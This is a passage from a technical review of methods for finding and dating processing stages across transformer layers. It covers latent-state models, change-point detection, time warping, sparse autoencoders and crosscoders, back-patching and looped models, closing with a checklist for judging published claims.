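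$$h_{\ell+1}=A_\ell h_\ell+c_\ell+B_{s_{\ell+1}}h_\ell+b_{s_{\ell+1}}+\text{variation}.$$

Here $A_\ell$ and $c_\ell$ describe what layer $\ell+1$ does to every input, while $B$ and $b$ describe what changes when an input is in state $s$. Neither the two reasoning studies nor Sarfati and colleagues fit a model of this kind. It would work only if a stage changes the hidden state in roughly the same directions at every layer where it occurs. In GPT-2 the main directions turn gradually across layers, which suggests that this may hold only between nearby layers.

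## Change points, time warping and features shared across layers

Researchers can also look for stages without assuming, as a latent-state model does, that all inputs pass through the same small set of states. Change-point detection divides the layers separately for each input, dynamic time warping matches the layers for one input to those for another, and shared feature dictionaries break hidden states into components that researchers can follow across layers.

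### The price of a boundary

Change-point detection cuts a series of readings into segments within which the readings stay about the same. If there are $K$ boundaries, placed after layers $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K$ of an $L$-layer model, the cost of the segmentation is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} C(\tau_k+1,\,\tau_{k+1})+\beta K,\qquad \tau_0=0,\quad \tau_{K+1}=L.$$

Here $C$ measures how badly one segment fits, usually as the sum of squared distances from the segment's average, and $\beta$ is the penalty for each boundary. Without a penalty, putting every layer in its own segment would minimize the total.

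Take the wavering readings HHLHLL, with H counted as 1 and L as 0.

| Boundaries | Best placement | Misfit | Cost if $\beta=0.2$ | Cost if $\beta=0.5$ | Cost if $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **1.5** |
| 1 | after layer 2 or layer 4 | 0.75 | 0.95 | **1.25** | 1.75 |
| 2 | after layers 2 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | after layers 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | **0.6** | 1.5 | 3 |

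Change-point detection divides the same six readings into four stages, two or one, depending on the penalty. Even the middle penalty doesn't settle whether the switch comes after layer 2 or layer 4. The HMM gave a higher probability to a switch after layer 2 because it included probabilities for how often each state produces a stray reading, whereas change-point detection uses only this one series.

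A 32-layer model allows about two billion segmentations, but the computer doesn't have to try them all. If $F(t)$ is the lowest cost for the first $t$ layers, then

$$F(t)=\min_{s<t}\big[F(s)+C(s+1,t)+\beta\big],$$

where $s$ is the last layer before the current segment. Starting from $F(0)=-\beta$, so that the first segment costs nothing extra, this takes only 528 segment costs.

Boundaries near the first or last layer are harder to detect. In a model with $L$ layers, a clean jump of size $\delta$ after layer $a$ adds $\delta^2 a(L-a)/L$ to the misfit of a single segment. With 32 layers, that is $8\delta^2$ for a jump after layer 16 and $1.9\delta^2$ for one after layer 2, so the early jump has to be about twice as large to justify a boundary. This matters because some proposed stages last only a few layers.

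The method also needs a suitable model of "no change". If a reading rises at every layer, fitting flat segments will probably produce a false boundary, just as an HMM splits steady growth into two states. Fitting a sloping line to each segment removes this error.

Change-point detection is the better choice when a researcher has only a few inputs, or when different inputs may go through different numbers of stages. It doesn't label the segments, so the researcher must make a further comparison to tell whether the second segment of one input involves the same work as the second segment of another. When there are many inputs that share the same stages, an HMM can use the inputs with clear stage boundaries to help locate the boundaries in the others.

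### A rule that always finds seven layers

A simpler rule marks the layers where some measurement changes most. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used such a rule in *When Shallow Wins* to count "reasoning hops" in Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 school maths problems. They averaged the length of the hidden states over all positions at each layer, and marked every layer where the change in this average reached the 75th percentile for that input.

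A 28-layer model has 27 changes between layers, and by this definition seven of them always qualify. The count was 7.00 when the model wrote out its reasoning, 7.00 when it didn't, and 7.00 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which also has 28 layers. The definition guarantees that these counts match, but Sahoo and colleagues cite the match among their reasons for thinking that written reasoning doesn't deepen the computation.

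Their depth score also uses the count. It includes the share of layers above the median length, which is always half, and the share of marked layers, which is always a quarter. After weighting, these constants contribute 0.275 to an average score of about 0.51. More than 90% of responses scored within 0.01 of one another. Much of that uniformity comes from the formula, though Sahoo and colleagues read it as uniform depth regardless of a problem's complexity.

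The rule can still locate the largest changes. All seven layers it marked fell between layers 20 and 28, where the hidden states grow fastest. But when the researchers added noise to one layer at a time, on 50 problems, noise in the middle layers had the largest effect. They suggest that reasoning happens in the middle layers and that the late layers amplify the result. Alternatively, the rule may detect little more than growth in vector length.

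Averaging over positions makes the estimated change points even less reliable, because one vector with a very large norm, such as the start-of-text token's, can dominate the average. A segmentation method that penalizes each added change point could at least return no change points.

### Stretching one input to fit another

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two series while allowing either to run ahead of the other. Let $c(i,j)$ be the mismatch between layer $i$ of the first input and layer $j$ of the second. The lowest total mismatch up to that pair is

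$$D(i,j)=c(i,j)+\min\{D(i-1,j),\;D(i,j-1),\;D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

The three options advance the first input, the second, or both, so neither input can go backwards. Suppose $c$ is 0 when two readings agree and 1 when they differ. The table gives $D$ for HHLLLL (rows) and HHHHLL (columns).

| | 1 (H) | 2 (H) | 3 (H) | 4 (H) | 5 (L) | 6 (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (H)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
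| **2 (H)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **3 (L)** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **4 (L)** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **5 (L)** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **6 (L)** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the two inputs layer by layer gives a distance of 2, because they differ at layers 3 and 4. Warping reduces the distance to 0. The best path matches the first two layers of the first input to the first four of the second, which recovers the two-layer delay.

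The same freedom lets DTW align unrelated series. Two series of H and L have a DTW distance of zero whenever they start with the same letter and switch letters the same number of times, however long each run lasts. If coin tosses decide every letter, two six-layer series have a 1.6% chance of being identical but a 12.3% chance of matching perfectly after warping. A low DTW distance is therefore weak evidence that two inputs go through the same stages.

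Xu, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Declarative Dynamic Time Warping for End-to-End Learning of Alignment Paths*, describe two ways to restrain the warp. One is a band, which forbids matches between steps that are too far apart. In the example, a band of two layers still permits the perfect match, whereas a band of one leaves a cost of 1. The other adds a penalty for running faster or slower than the other series. If $\phi(t)$ is the time in the second series that corresponds to time $t$ in the first, they minimise

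$$\int_0^1 L\big(x(t)-y(\phi(t))\big)\,dt+\lambda\int_0^1(\phi'(t)-1)^2\,dt,$$

where $L$ measures mismatch and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the two series closer to the same pace. Both restraints require a prior view of how much timing can vary. If onsets really range from layer 8 to layer 16, a band of four layers will hide half of that range.

Controls show how much of a good match comes from the warping itself. The researcher shuffles one series, or replaces it with one from an unrelated input, and runs the warping again. The original match is evidence of shared order only if it is better than the matches from these controls.

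Researchers can also check an alignment against an independent measurement. In *Neural Latent Aligner*, Cho, Chang and Anumanchipalli (2023) aligned brain recordings from two people who read the same sentences aloud several times. They tested the alignment against estimated movements of the speakers' mouths, which their unsupervised model had not used, and found better agreement than with other unsupervised methods. They also mention an earlier model whose designers allowed only piecewise linear warps, to keep it from fitting noise.

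DTW suits pairs of inputs that should go through the same steps in the same order, such as one question in two wordings. It doesn't require the number of stages to be set in advance. But it only matches layers between the two inputs and doesn't mark stage boundaries, and wherever both series are flat, many matchings fit equally well.

### Matching spoken and written questions

*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies DTW inside language models that accept speech. These models often answer a question less accurately when it is spoken than when it is written. The paper uses DTW to match positions in the spoken question to words in the written one, and matches the layers in a separate step.

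They took the hidden states of both versions at a single layer (10 or 20, depending on the question set) and used DTW to match the speech frames to the text tokens. They then kept this match fixed and computed CKA between every speech layer and every text layer. For each speech layer, they independently picked the text layer with the highest CKA, so the matched layers did not have to be in order.

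Two of the four models, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, showed a clear pattern. Their early speech layers did not resemble any text layer. The similarity rose in the middle layers, but on one set of questions each speech layer resembled about six text layers almost equally well, which gives only a rough idea of whether speech lags behind text. Late speech layers often had the same best-matching text layer.

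Limiting the warping to a band of 64 positions did not change the layer matches. When Hsu and colleagues shuffled the text positions as a control, the rise in similarity from early to middle layers shrank by 0.09 to 0.13 in all four combinations of model and question set. But they apparently shuffled after the warping, so the warping was not fitted to the shuffled text. The layer used for warping was also always in the middle phase, which may have increased similarity there.

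In another control, they dropped the warping, used one hidden state per question, and compared each spoken question with its own text and with the text of other questions. Only one of the four combinations passed all their criteria. For MiniCPM-o on one question set, the rise in similarity was slightly smaller for the right text than for the wrong ones. The alignment therefore depends on word order, but it is less certain that it reflects each question's meaning.

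Comparing what each layer adds to the residual stream gave a different result. Each speech layer's addition was most similar to that of the text layer with the same number, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.3, against 0.03 for other pairs. This could mean that speech and text go through the same steps at the same depth, or that each layer writes in its own characteristic directions regardless of what it is processing. If the second explanation is right, warping across layers using raw additions would match layer 12 to layer 12 even if one input were at a much earlier processing stage than the other.

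Similar hidden states also didn't guarantee similar results. Qwen2.5-Omni answered some questions correctly only from text and others only from speech. In both cases, the model favoured the right answer more strongly over the last six layers when given the version it answered correctly. A good match in the middle layers therefore doesn't show that later layers will process both versions the same way.

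### One dictionary for all layers

A sparse autoencoder describes each hidden state as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. It turns a hidden state $x$ into a long list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the state as

$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_j z_j d_j.$$

Each $d_j$ is a learned direction, and $z_j$ measures how strongly feature $j$ is active. Ideally, each feature represents something recognisable, such as the name of a city. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, which makes it hard to tell whether a feature at layer 6 is the same as one at layer 12.

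In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single autoencoder on the hidden states from all layers, treating each layer's state as a separate example. They mainly studied Pythia models and allowed 32 active features per hidden state. For a single token, many features were active at only one layer, and that layer could differ from token to token. The researchers had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on.

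To measure this, they treated a feature's activity as a distribution over layers and split its variance in two:

$$\text{Var}(L\mid j)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L\mid T,j)]}_{\text{within a token}}+\underbrace{\text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[L\mid T,j])}_{\text{between tokens}}.$$

Here $L$ is the layer, $T$ the token and $j$ the feature. Suppose a feature is equally active at layers 5 to 7 for half of the tokens and at layers 13 to 15 for the rest. The variance in layer is 0.67 within a token and 16 between tokens, so the within-token variance is 4% of the total. In the real models, this share was roughly 1 to 10%. According to the abstract, the variance is about two orders of magnitude greater across tokens than within one, which fits only the lower end of this range.

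The differences between tokens were also large in absolute terms. The variance of a single feature's activity across layers, taken over all tokens, was 54 to 88% of the variance for all features together. If total activity were spread evenly over 24 layers, a feature at 70%, with 5% of its variance within a token, would have a standard deviation of 5.8 layers over all tokens but 1.3 layers within one token.

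This is some of the broadest evidence that similar content appears at different depths in different inputs, because nobody chose the features in advance. It doesn't establish that the same work starts at different layers. A direction could mean one thing at layer 3 and another at layer 15, and the analysis would then treat two features as one. A feature can also drop out of the strongest 32 at some layer because others have become stronger, even though its information is still there.

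Drift is also a problem, because a feature whose direction changes between layers will seem to switch off. Lawson and colleagues tested this by translating every layer with the tuned lens before training. Features then stayed active over more layers within a token, as expected if drift had cut some of them short. Their spread over all tokens fell to around 40% of the total. The researchers consider their findings qualitatively unchanged but call drift a significant obstacle. They also looked for near-copies of one feature at different layers and found few.

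This kind of dictionary is most useful when a researcher wants onsets for individual tokens but doesn't know which properties to probe for. It works best across neighbouring layers, because the way features are encoded has had few layers in which to change.

### Crosscoders

Crosscoders handle a changing code better. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced them in what they call a preliminary note. A crosscoder reads a token's hidden states at several layers together, produces one list of features, and rebuilds each layer from that list:

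$$z=S\Big(\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell}E_\ell^{\top}x_\ell+b\Big)\Big),\qquad \hat{x}_\ell=D_\ell z+b_\ell.$$

The matrix $E_\ell$ encodes layer $\ell$, $D_\ell$ reconstructs it, and $S$ keeps only the strongest features. A feature can have a different direction at each layer but has only one activation per token, shared by all layers. Lawson and colleagues abandoned a similar design because they could not use it to plot a feature's activation across layers.

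The crosscoder's weights therefore don't show that a feature's timing varies between inputs. If the feature's onsets are spread evenly over layers 8 to 16, its weights will rise steadily across those layers, as the average accuracy did in the probing example. The crosscoder might instead learn a separate feature for each onset layer, and a researcher would then count nine features when there is only one.

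The weights can mislead in another way. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight layers from the middle of four language models. They blanked out one layer at a time and measured $S_\ell$, the relative change in a feature's activity, then calculated

$$c=\frac{\sum_\ell S_\ell}{\max_\ell S_\ell}.$$

This ratio is 1 if a feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all of them. In Pythia 410M it averaged about 2. The same ratio calculated from the sizes of the output weights was above 7, so features that seem to span the whole range may depend on only a couple of layers.

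Demou and colleagues roughly doubled the average by linking the weights of different layers and randomly blanking out layers during training. The new features more often matched a recognisable concept, according to GPT-4o-mini. But blanking penalises any feature that relies on a single layer, so the training itself produces some of the spread, and the higher average can't show that the language model uses the same feature across those layers. Linking the weights without blanking also improved results on classification tasks in all four models.

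*ChronoLens* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which weights can make a shared feature look specific to one condition. It compares conditions other than layers, such as periods of time. To guard against this error, it trains a second crosscoder as a null comparison and relies on the first only if the first finds at least twice as many specific features as the second.

Newer designs may suit the study of timing better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes causal crosscoders, which read only from the current layer and earlier ones. This stops them from using layer 20 to decide that a feature is present and then assigning some of it to layer 10, as an ordinary crosscoder can. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) gives each layer its own features and trains them to predict those of the next layer, working backwards from the output,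 so a feature can start at different layers for different tokens. But as with the tuned lens, training a layer to predict a later one could make an event seem to happen earlier than it does.

For now, a crosscoder is better for following a feature whose direction changes, as long as its timing is roughly fixed. A single autoencoder for all layers is better when the timing varies but the direction is stable. When both vary, neither method separates the change in timing from the change in direction.

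### When a feature appears and when the work happens

Even a perfect dictionary describes what the residual stream contains rather than what each layer does. If layer 8 of a 24-layer model writes a feature marking the subject as plural and no later layer removes it, the feature stays active to the end. The average layer at which it is active, like a probe's centre of mass, is then well after layer 8. Delaying the onset by eight layers would move that average by only four.

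The layer where the feature switches on is a better estimate of when the stage occurs. But as with the logit lens, a feature can cross its threshold because one layer made a large change or because several layers made small ones.

Researchers can separate these cases because the residual stream is a sum. If $e$ is the direction that the encoder reads, then

$$e\cdot h_\ell=e\cdot h_0+\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}e\cdot F_k(h_{k-1}),$$

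so each layer's contribution to the reading is available separately. Where the autoencoder rescales its inputs, as in the work of Lawson and colleagues, the researcher has to apply the same rescaling to every term.

A large contribution still shows only when the information reached this position. An attention head in layer 12 may have copied "plural" from an earlier word, where layer 3 had already computed it. To find which layer first computed it, the researcher has to trace the head's input back to that word and repeat the calculation there.

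## How to test whether the stages found are real

An HMM or a change-point method will often return stage boundaries even where the model's computation doesn't change. Statistical tests on recorded hidden states alone can rule out several other explanations for these boundaries. To find out whether a stage does anything, researchers have to change the model's computation. They can also try their methods on models whose intermediate steps they already know.

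### Too many states, or a lucky fit

An HMM with more states can always fit its own data at least as well, so researchers should choose the number of states on texts they didn't use for fitting. For each new text, they add up the probabilities of all paths through the states. The logarithm of this total is a sum of one-step predictions,

$$\log P(o)=\sum_{\ell}\log P(o_\ell\mid o_1,\dots,o_{\ell-1}),$$

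so the score never uses a later layer to explain an earlier one. They try one state, then two, and so on until the score on new texts stops improving. As with the task classifier for saturation events, all tokens from one text must stay on the same side of the split.

Fitting can settle on a local optimum, so researchers repeat it with several random seeds and on separate halves of the data. They then use each fitted model to label the same third set of texts. State numbers are arbitrary, so they have to match the states across models before comparing labels.

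High agreement between labels can be misleading. Suppose one fit always puts the boundary after layer 16 of 32, and another puts it after layer 15 or layer 17 at random. The two fits give the same label to 97% of readings but share no information about individual texts. A better test is whether the texts with late onsets in one fit also have late onsets in the other.

### Planting an onset

Repeated fits can agree on the wrong onset layer, so researchers also need test data with known onsets. They can create it by taking recorded hidden states from texts without the event and adding a fixed vector at every layer from a chosen onset onward. This keeps the real differences between layers and texts, which data simulated from the HMM would leave out. The onset should vary between texts in one set and stay the same in another, and a third set should contain no event.

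A method can have a small average error without detecting the onsets at all. If the planted onsets are spread evenly over layers 8 to 16, a method that always outputs layer 12 is wrong by only 2.2 layers on average. Plotting estimated against true onsets would reveal this, because the estimates would not rise with the true values. The method's probabilities also need checking. When it gives a layer a probability of 70%, the planted onset should be there about 70% of the time. An ordinary HMM will probably be overconfident, because it assumes that neighbouring readings within a stage are independent, and they aren't.

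### Smooth drift

Adding states to a hidden Markov model (HMM) improves its fit even when there are no stages. If a reading rises steadily from 0 to 1 through the layers, an HMM that divides the rise into $K$ equal steps leaves $1/K^2$ of the variance unexplained. Testing on new texts doesn't expose the problem, because their readings rise in the same way. Each doubling of the number of states raises the log-likelihood by about 0.69 nats per reading, minus a small penalty for the extra switches between states, until the steps are about as small as the noise.

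Drift can also look like a stage whose timing varies between texts. If the reading rises by 1/16 per layer in one text and 1/24 in another, it reaches 0.5 at layer 8 in the first and layer 12 in the second. A two-state HMM would then place the same "stage" four layers later in the second text.

A hidden Markov model (HMM) can divide a smooth curve into stages that aren't real. To test for this, researchers can fit a null model in which the measurements drift smoothly, at different speeds in different texts. They then use it to simulate a few hundred data sets and fit the HMM to each of them. If the HMM beats the smooth model by more on the real data than in, say, 95% of the simulations, smooth drift is an unlikely explanation for the stages. This result applies only to the kind of drift that the researchers simulated, so they should also check single inputs for an abrupt change.

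### A baseline that knows only the layer number

In the six-layer example, half of a large set of inputs might give the readings HHLLLL and the other half HHHHLL. A baseline that uses only how often readings are high at each layer would predict layers 1, 2, 5 and 6 with certainty, but give high and low equal probability at layers 3 and 4. It would therefore give each input a probability of 0.25.

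The best-fitting ordered HMM with two states assigns a probability of 0.22 to the first input and 0.10 to the second. Its states are correct, but it predicts worse than the baseline because it wrongly allows a switch after any layer. If the chance of switching can depend on the layer, each input gets a probability of 0.5. A fair test therefore compares predictions from the layer number alone with predictions from the layer number and the state together. If every input switched at the same layer, both sets of predictions would be perfect, and including the state would not improve them.

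A state could also beat this baseline by tracking the text's topic, which affects neighbouring layers in the same way. Adding the previous reading to the baseline makes it harder to pass the test by tracking topic alone. The evidence is most convincing when the stages predict something that wasn't used in the fitting, such as whether the model's answer is right. In the brain study of temporally unconstrained decoding, for instance, the decoders' timing predicted reaction times. Researchers should also run the whole analysis on an untrained network, because ordered saturation events appeared in untrained networks too.

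### A language with known intermediate steps

In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models*, Jack Parley trained transformers on an artificial language. Each sentence starts as a single root symbol. In each of three rounds, every symbol is replaced by two or three others, which produces a string of 8 to 27 tokens. The transformers must predict the last token from the rest, without being given the root or intermediate symbols.

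Recovering the hidden symbols is difficult because three neighbouring tokens can match a rule by accident. The best possible method makes two passes. The inside pass combines tokens into hidden symbols, then combines those into higher-level symbols. The outside pass uses the surrounding symbols to rule out accidental matches and predict the missing token.

The transformers' layers followed roughly this order. Parley examined three hidden symbols, and probes for the most abstract one reached their full accuracy by halfway through the layers in both a 6-layer and a 12-layer model. The same step therefore took about three layers in one model and six in the other. Predictions of the last token then kept improving through the second half of the layers.

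The order depended on the training data. When every symbol expanded into three, so that all sentences had the same structure, a 3-layer transformer worked through one level of the grammar per layer. After layer $k$, a probe could predict the last token about as well as $k$ levels of rules allow. With varying structures, Parley could not get a 3-layer transformer to reach the best possible loss, even by making it wider and training it longer. So the split between the two halves doesn't result simply from stacking layers.

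Knowing the grammar also helps show what information the model uses. Parley's formula gives a loss of about 1.21 nats for a predictor that uses only the previous two tokens. Early in training, the transformer's loss levelled off near this value, then fell further as probes became able to read the hidden symbols. "Stagewise" in the title refers to these steps in training, not to layers.

The study offers little evidence on whether timing varies between inputs. When Parley divided the sentences into four groups by length, predictions improved across the layers in roughly the same way in each group. This is mild evidence for a shared schedule, but each group's curve is an average, which could hide differences between sentences. The probes also can't show that the model uses the symbols. A useful next step would be to fit a latent-state model to these transformers without giving it the symbols,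 and compare the layers where its stages begin with the layers where the symbols become readable in each sentence.

### Moving a hidden state between layers

If a stage is the same work at different layers, moving a hidden state should have an effect that researchers can predict. Suppose the stage starts at layer 8 in input A and at layer 14 in input B. After layer 10, A is two layers into the stage. If A's hidden state replaces B's after layer 10, B should finish the stage about six layers early. If it replaces B's after layer 16, B should finish on time, because B would be two layers into the stage by then anyway. In general, the effect should depend on the distance from each onset:

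$$\text{effect}=f(\ell_s-\tau_s,\;\ell_t-\tau_t),$$

where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the source and target layers and $\tau_s$ and $\tau_t$ are the onsets in the two inputs.

The two inputs should be versions of the same question so that the copied state doesn't carry over a different answer. Copying the state to a layer only one or two away gives weak evidence, since models still work when adjacent layers are swapped. Researchers need to rescale the copied vector because the norms of hidden states increase with depth.

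### Back-patching

In the best-known experiments of this kind, called back-patching, Biran and colleagues moved hidden states back to earlier layers within a single question.

They built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata and tried to remove those a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, they dropped the question about "Imagine" if the model also answered "Yoko Ono" when they left out the song or the word "performer". They then selected questions that a model got wrong even though it answered each step correctly on its own. The table shows how many of these questions back-patching corrected with at least one pair of layers.

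| Model | Possible pairs of layers | Corrected at the first entity ("Imagine") | Corrected at the final word ("is") |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 780 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 63% | 62% |

A question counts as corrected if any one pair produces the right answer, so luck could account for some of the corrections. If each of 496 pairs independently had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer, 39% of the questions would count as corrected. Real pairs are not independent, so the share due to luck would be lower, but the 70-billion-parameter model still had over six times as many chances as the 8-billion one. The same criterion explains why 100% of the questions that were already right stayed right, since each needed only one pair that did no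 harm.

The layers where back-patching worked are more informative than the totals. In LLaMA 2 13B, successful moves at the first entity mostly started from early layers, where the model resolves the first step. At the final word, they mostly went from later layers back to early ones. This fits Biran and colleagues' explanation that the second step came too late. They do not consider back-patching a practical way to answer questions, because only some pairs of layers work and they can't tell in advance which ones. A stricter test would find the layer where the model resolves the first step in each question, use it to choose a single pair of layers, and compare the result with a random move of the same size.

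### Extra computation or better-placed information

*Auto-Patching* (2025) later narrowed the choice of layers by keeping the source and target five layers apart for every question. Accuracy was highest with source layers around 10 to 12. This makes success by chance much less likely, but it assumes that the same layers suit every question. If a stage starts at different layers for different questions, a fixed choice will be too early for some and too late for others.

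*Back Attention* (2025) built a similar shortcut into the model, letting lower layers attend to hidden states from higher ones after a first full pass. A one-layer transformer with this addition learned faster than an ordinary one-layer transformer and needed 56.7% of the parameters of a two-layer one. Lower layers can therefore learn to use higher-layer states, but this doesn't show that they do so in a standard model, which isn't trained for this.

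Back-patching also gives a model extra computation, which might help even if timing isn't the problem. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) tested this in models that answer questions about images. The researchers back-patched the image tokens and, as a control, the matching tokens in text versions of the same tasks. In most settings, back-patching helped more on the image versions than on the text versions for a majority of layer pairs. The researchers conclude that image information takes a usable form too late for the language layers, and that back-patching supplies it earlier. But if the models already did better on the text versions, they had less room to improve on them.

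Liu and colleagues argue that shallow layers recall many associated facts at once. If so, back-patching could help just by running those layers again, so that they recall the right fact the second time. A corrected answer therefore doesn't establish a fixed sequence of steps.

Researchers can also copy hidden states into later layers to see which layers an input can skip. In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), copying early states into the final layers of Qwen2-VL-2B hardly changed the output when the states came from image tokens (an average shift of 0.009), but the output collapsed when they came from text tokens (11.4). The paper concludes that the image tokens are already fully processed when they enter the language layers. However, the final layers may hardly read the image tokens, in which case even random vectors there would do little harm. If the text tokens included the last position,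 replacing them would also have overwritten the prediction. Random vectors of the same length would be a useful control for both explanations.

### Processing that changes with the kind of input

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models predict the next symbol in long strings generated by HMMs. Here the HMM generates the input rather than describing the layers, so the researchers can calculate the best prediction exactly.

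The Principal Activations Probe first reduces a layer's hidden states to the few directions in which they vary most. A linear probe then tries to recover from these directions a quantity that some algorithm would compute, such as the probability of each state in a hidden Markov model. To test whether the language model uses this quantity, the method runs the model on two strings that imply different values of it, then changes the hidden state in one run at a single layer and position. The change either copies the whole hidden state from the other run, copies only the part along the selected directions, or is the smallest one that makes the probe give the other string's value. If the model uses the quantity, its prediction should change to match the other string's value.

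Dai and colleagues compared two kinds of input in Qwen-3-1.7B. In the first, the HMM changes state slowly and its symbols are noisy, so a good predictor has to combine evidence from many symbols. In the second, the latest symbol is almost enough to identify the state. Probes could recover simple statistics about pairs of neighbouring symbols in both cases, but changing those statistics altered predictions only in the second, where it worked nearly as well as changing the state probabilities. The model therefore relied on different information depending on the input, which probing alone would not have shown.

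Interventions also worked at different layers for the two kinds of input. For the first kind, the state probabilities were already readable in the first few layers, but even replacing the whole hidden state there did not redirect the prediction. For the second kind, the same replacement did. The stage may start later when the input needs more context, but a simpler explanation is that the researchers replaced the state at only one position, so later layers could still read the original earlier symbols. That would matter much more when the prediction depends on many symbols than when the last one is enough. Both kinds of input could then go through the same operations at the same layers. Replacing the states at all positions would test this.

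Dai and colleagues also found that another model, OLMo-2-1B, contained readable state probabilities but did not respond to the interventions. They interpret this as information the model doesn't use. But they scored the interventions against the ideal prediction for the other string rather than OLMo's own prediction for it. After the last layer, replacing the whole hidden state must reproduce OLMo's own prediction for the other string, so a failure there would only show that OLMo predicts these strings badly.

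### Running the same layers again

In a standard transformer, layers 10 and 20 differ in their weights and in how much processing has come before them. Looped models separate these two differences by running the same block of layers several times. If a block of four layers runs eight times, its third layer can be examined at eight points in the computation with the same weights. A latent state that appears at that layer in every loop may only reflect the layer's weights, but one that appears there only from the fifth loop onward must reflect the earlier processing.

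*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, by Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, examined four looped models on 256 school maths problems and found that stages mostly repeat in every loop. In Ouro, which was trained from the start to run in loops, each loop resembled a full pass through an ordinary Llama model, with similar changes in how widely attention spreads. In later loops, Ouro's early layers undid the previous loop's progress towards the next token, and later layers restored it. In a Llama model converted to run in loops, the repeated block went through only the middle stages, while separate layers before and after it handled the first and last stages. Huginn, a third model, did not show the usual attention stages. Its hidden states became more useful for answering questions over about ten loops and then stopped improving.

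Some of this repetition is unavoidable. In three of the four models, the hidden states settled into a cycle, with each layer producing nearly the same state in every loop. The same weights applied to the same states must produce the same attention patterns. If a loop ends in the same state it started in, the layers' changes have cancelled out, and the repeated stages may contribute nothing further to the answer. The loops before the cycle settles are therefore more informative.

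Ouro never settled, and its stages drifted when it ran for more loops than in training. To test whether this instability caused the drift, Blayney and colleagues trained small models that differed mainly in how much of the old state they carried into the next loop. They trained the models with up to 16 loops and tested them with up to 128. The stages stayed as they were in training when the carry-over factor was 0.25, but when it was 1, they drifted and predictions got worse beyond the trained range.

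A different design spreads the work over the loops. Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi (2026), in *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, let a learned gate decide how much of each loop's result to keep:

$$h^{(r)}=g^{(r)}\odot h^{(r-1)}+(1-g^{(r)})\odot o^{(r)}.$$

Here $h^{(r)}$ is the state after loop $r$, $o^{(r)}$ is the block's proposed new state, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors element by element. A gate value of 1 keeps the old state, and 0 replaces it with the proposed one. Hegazy and colleagues' large model runs five shared layers six times. Its hidden states before and after the first loop were almost identical (CKA 0.996). The states after loops 2 to 6 also resembled one another (CKA at least 0.907) but differed sharply from the first two. They describe this as a transition between two phases.

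The loss, however, fell from 5.29 to 3.77 nats in the first loop, where CKA shows almost no change, and to 3.14 in the second. A large change in geometry is therefore an unreliable guide to when the model's predictions improve most. Because CKA pools many tokens, it also can't show whether they all change in the same loop.

### Do harder inputs need more loops?

Hegazy and colleagues sorted tokens by their loss before the first loop. Over six loops, the loss of the easiest tenth fell by 0.49 nats and that of the hardest tenth by 5.02. They interpret this as the model directing more computation to harder tokens. But loss can't fall below zero, so a token whose loss starts at 0.5 nats can't improve by more than that. A larger improvement also doesn't mean that a token needed more loops, since every token went through all six.

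In four example prompts, the gates differed between tokens more in how much of the state they replaced than in when they replaced it. They replaced more for content words than for words such as "the", and the tokens with the most replacement in the first loop tended to have the most in the sixth. Four prompts are a small sample, and training may have favoured early results because each training step stopped after a randomly chosen number of loops.

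The ten-loop improvement in Huginn is also an average, so neither study shows that the number of loops needed varies with the input. To find out, researchers could record the loop after which each token's prediction stops changing and check whether that loop comes later in harder versions of the same question. Running more loops than necessary can raise the loss, as in the gated model, where it was 2.68 after six loops and 2.74 after twelve.

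### A checklist for published claims

| Question | What a "no" leaves open |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers date the stage in individual inputs? | The stage may exist only in the average. |
| Did they choose the number of states on new texts, and did repeated fits agree on individual onsets? | The states may describe noise or one lucky fit. |
| Did the method recover planted onsets and find none where there were none? | The dates may come from the method. |
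| Did the states beat smooth drift at varying speeds? | The method may have cut up a curve. |
| Did the states predict anything beyond the layer number and the previous reading? | They may only label layers or topics. |
| Did the result disappear in an untrained network? | It may come from the architecture. |
| Did the researchers predict the effect of an intervention in advance and compare it with a control? | The effect may come from luck or extra computation. |
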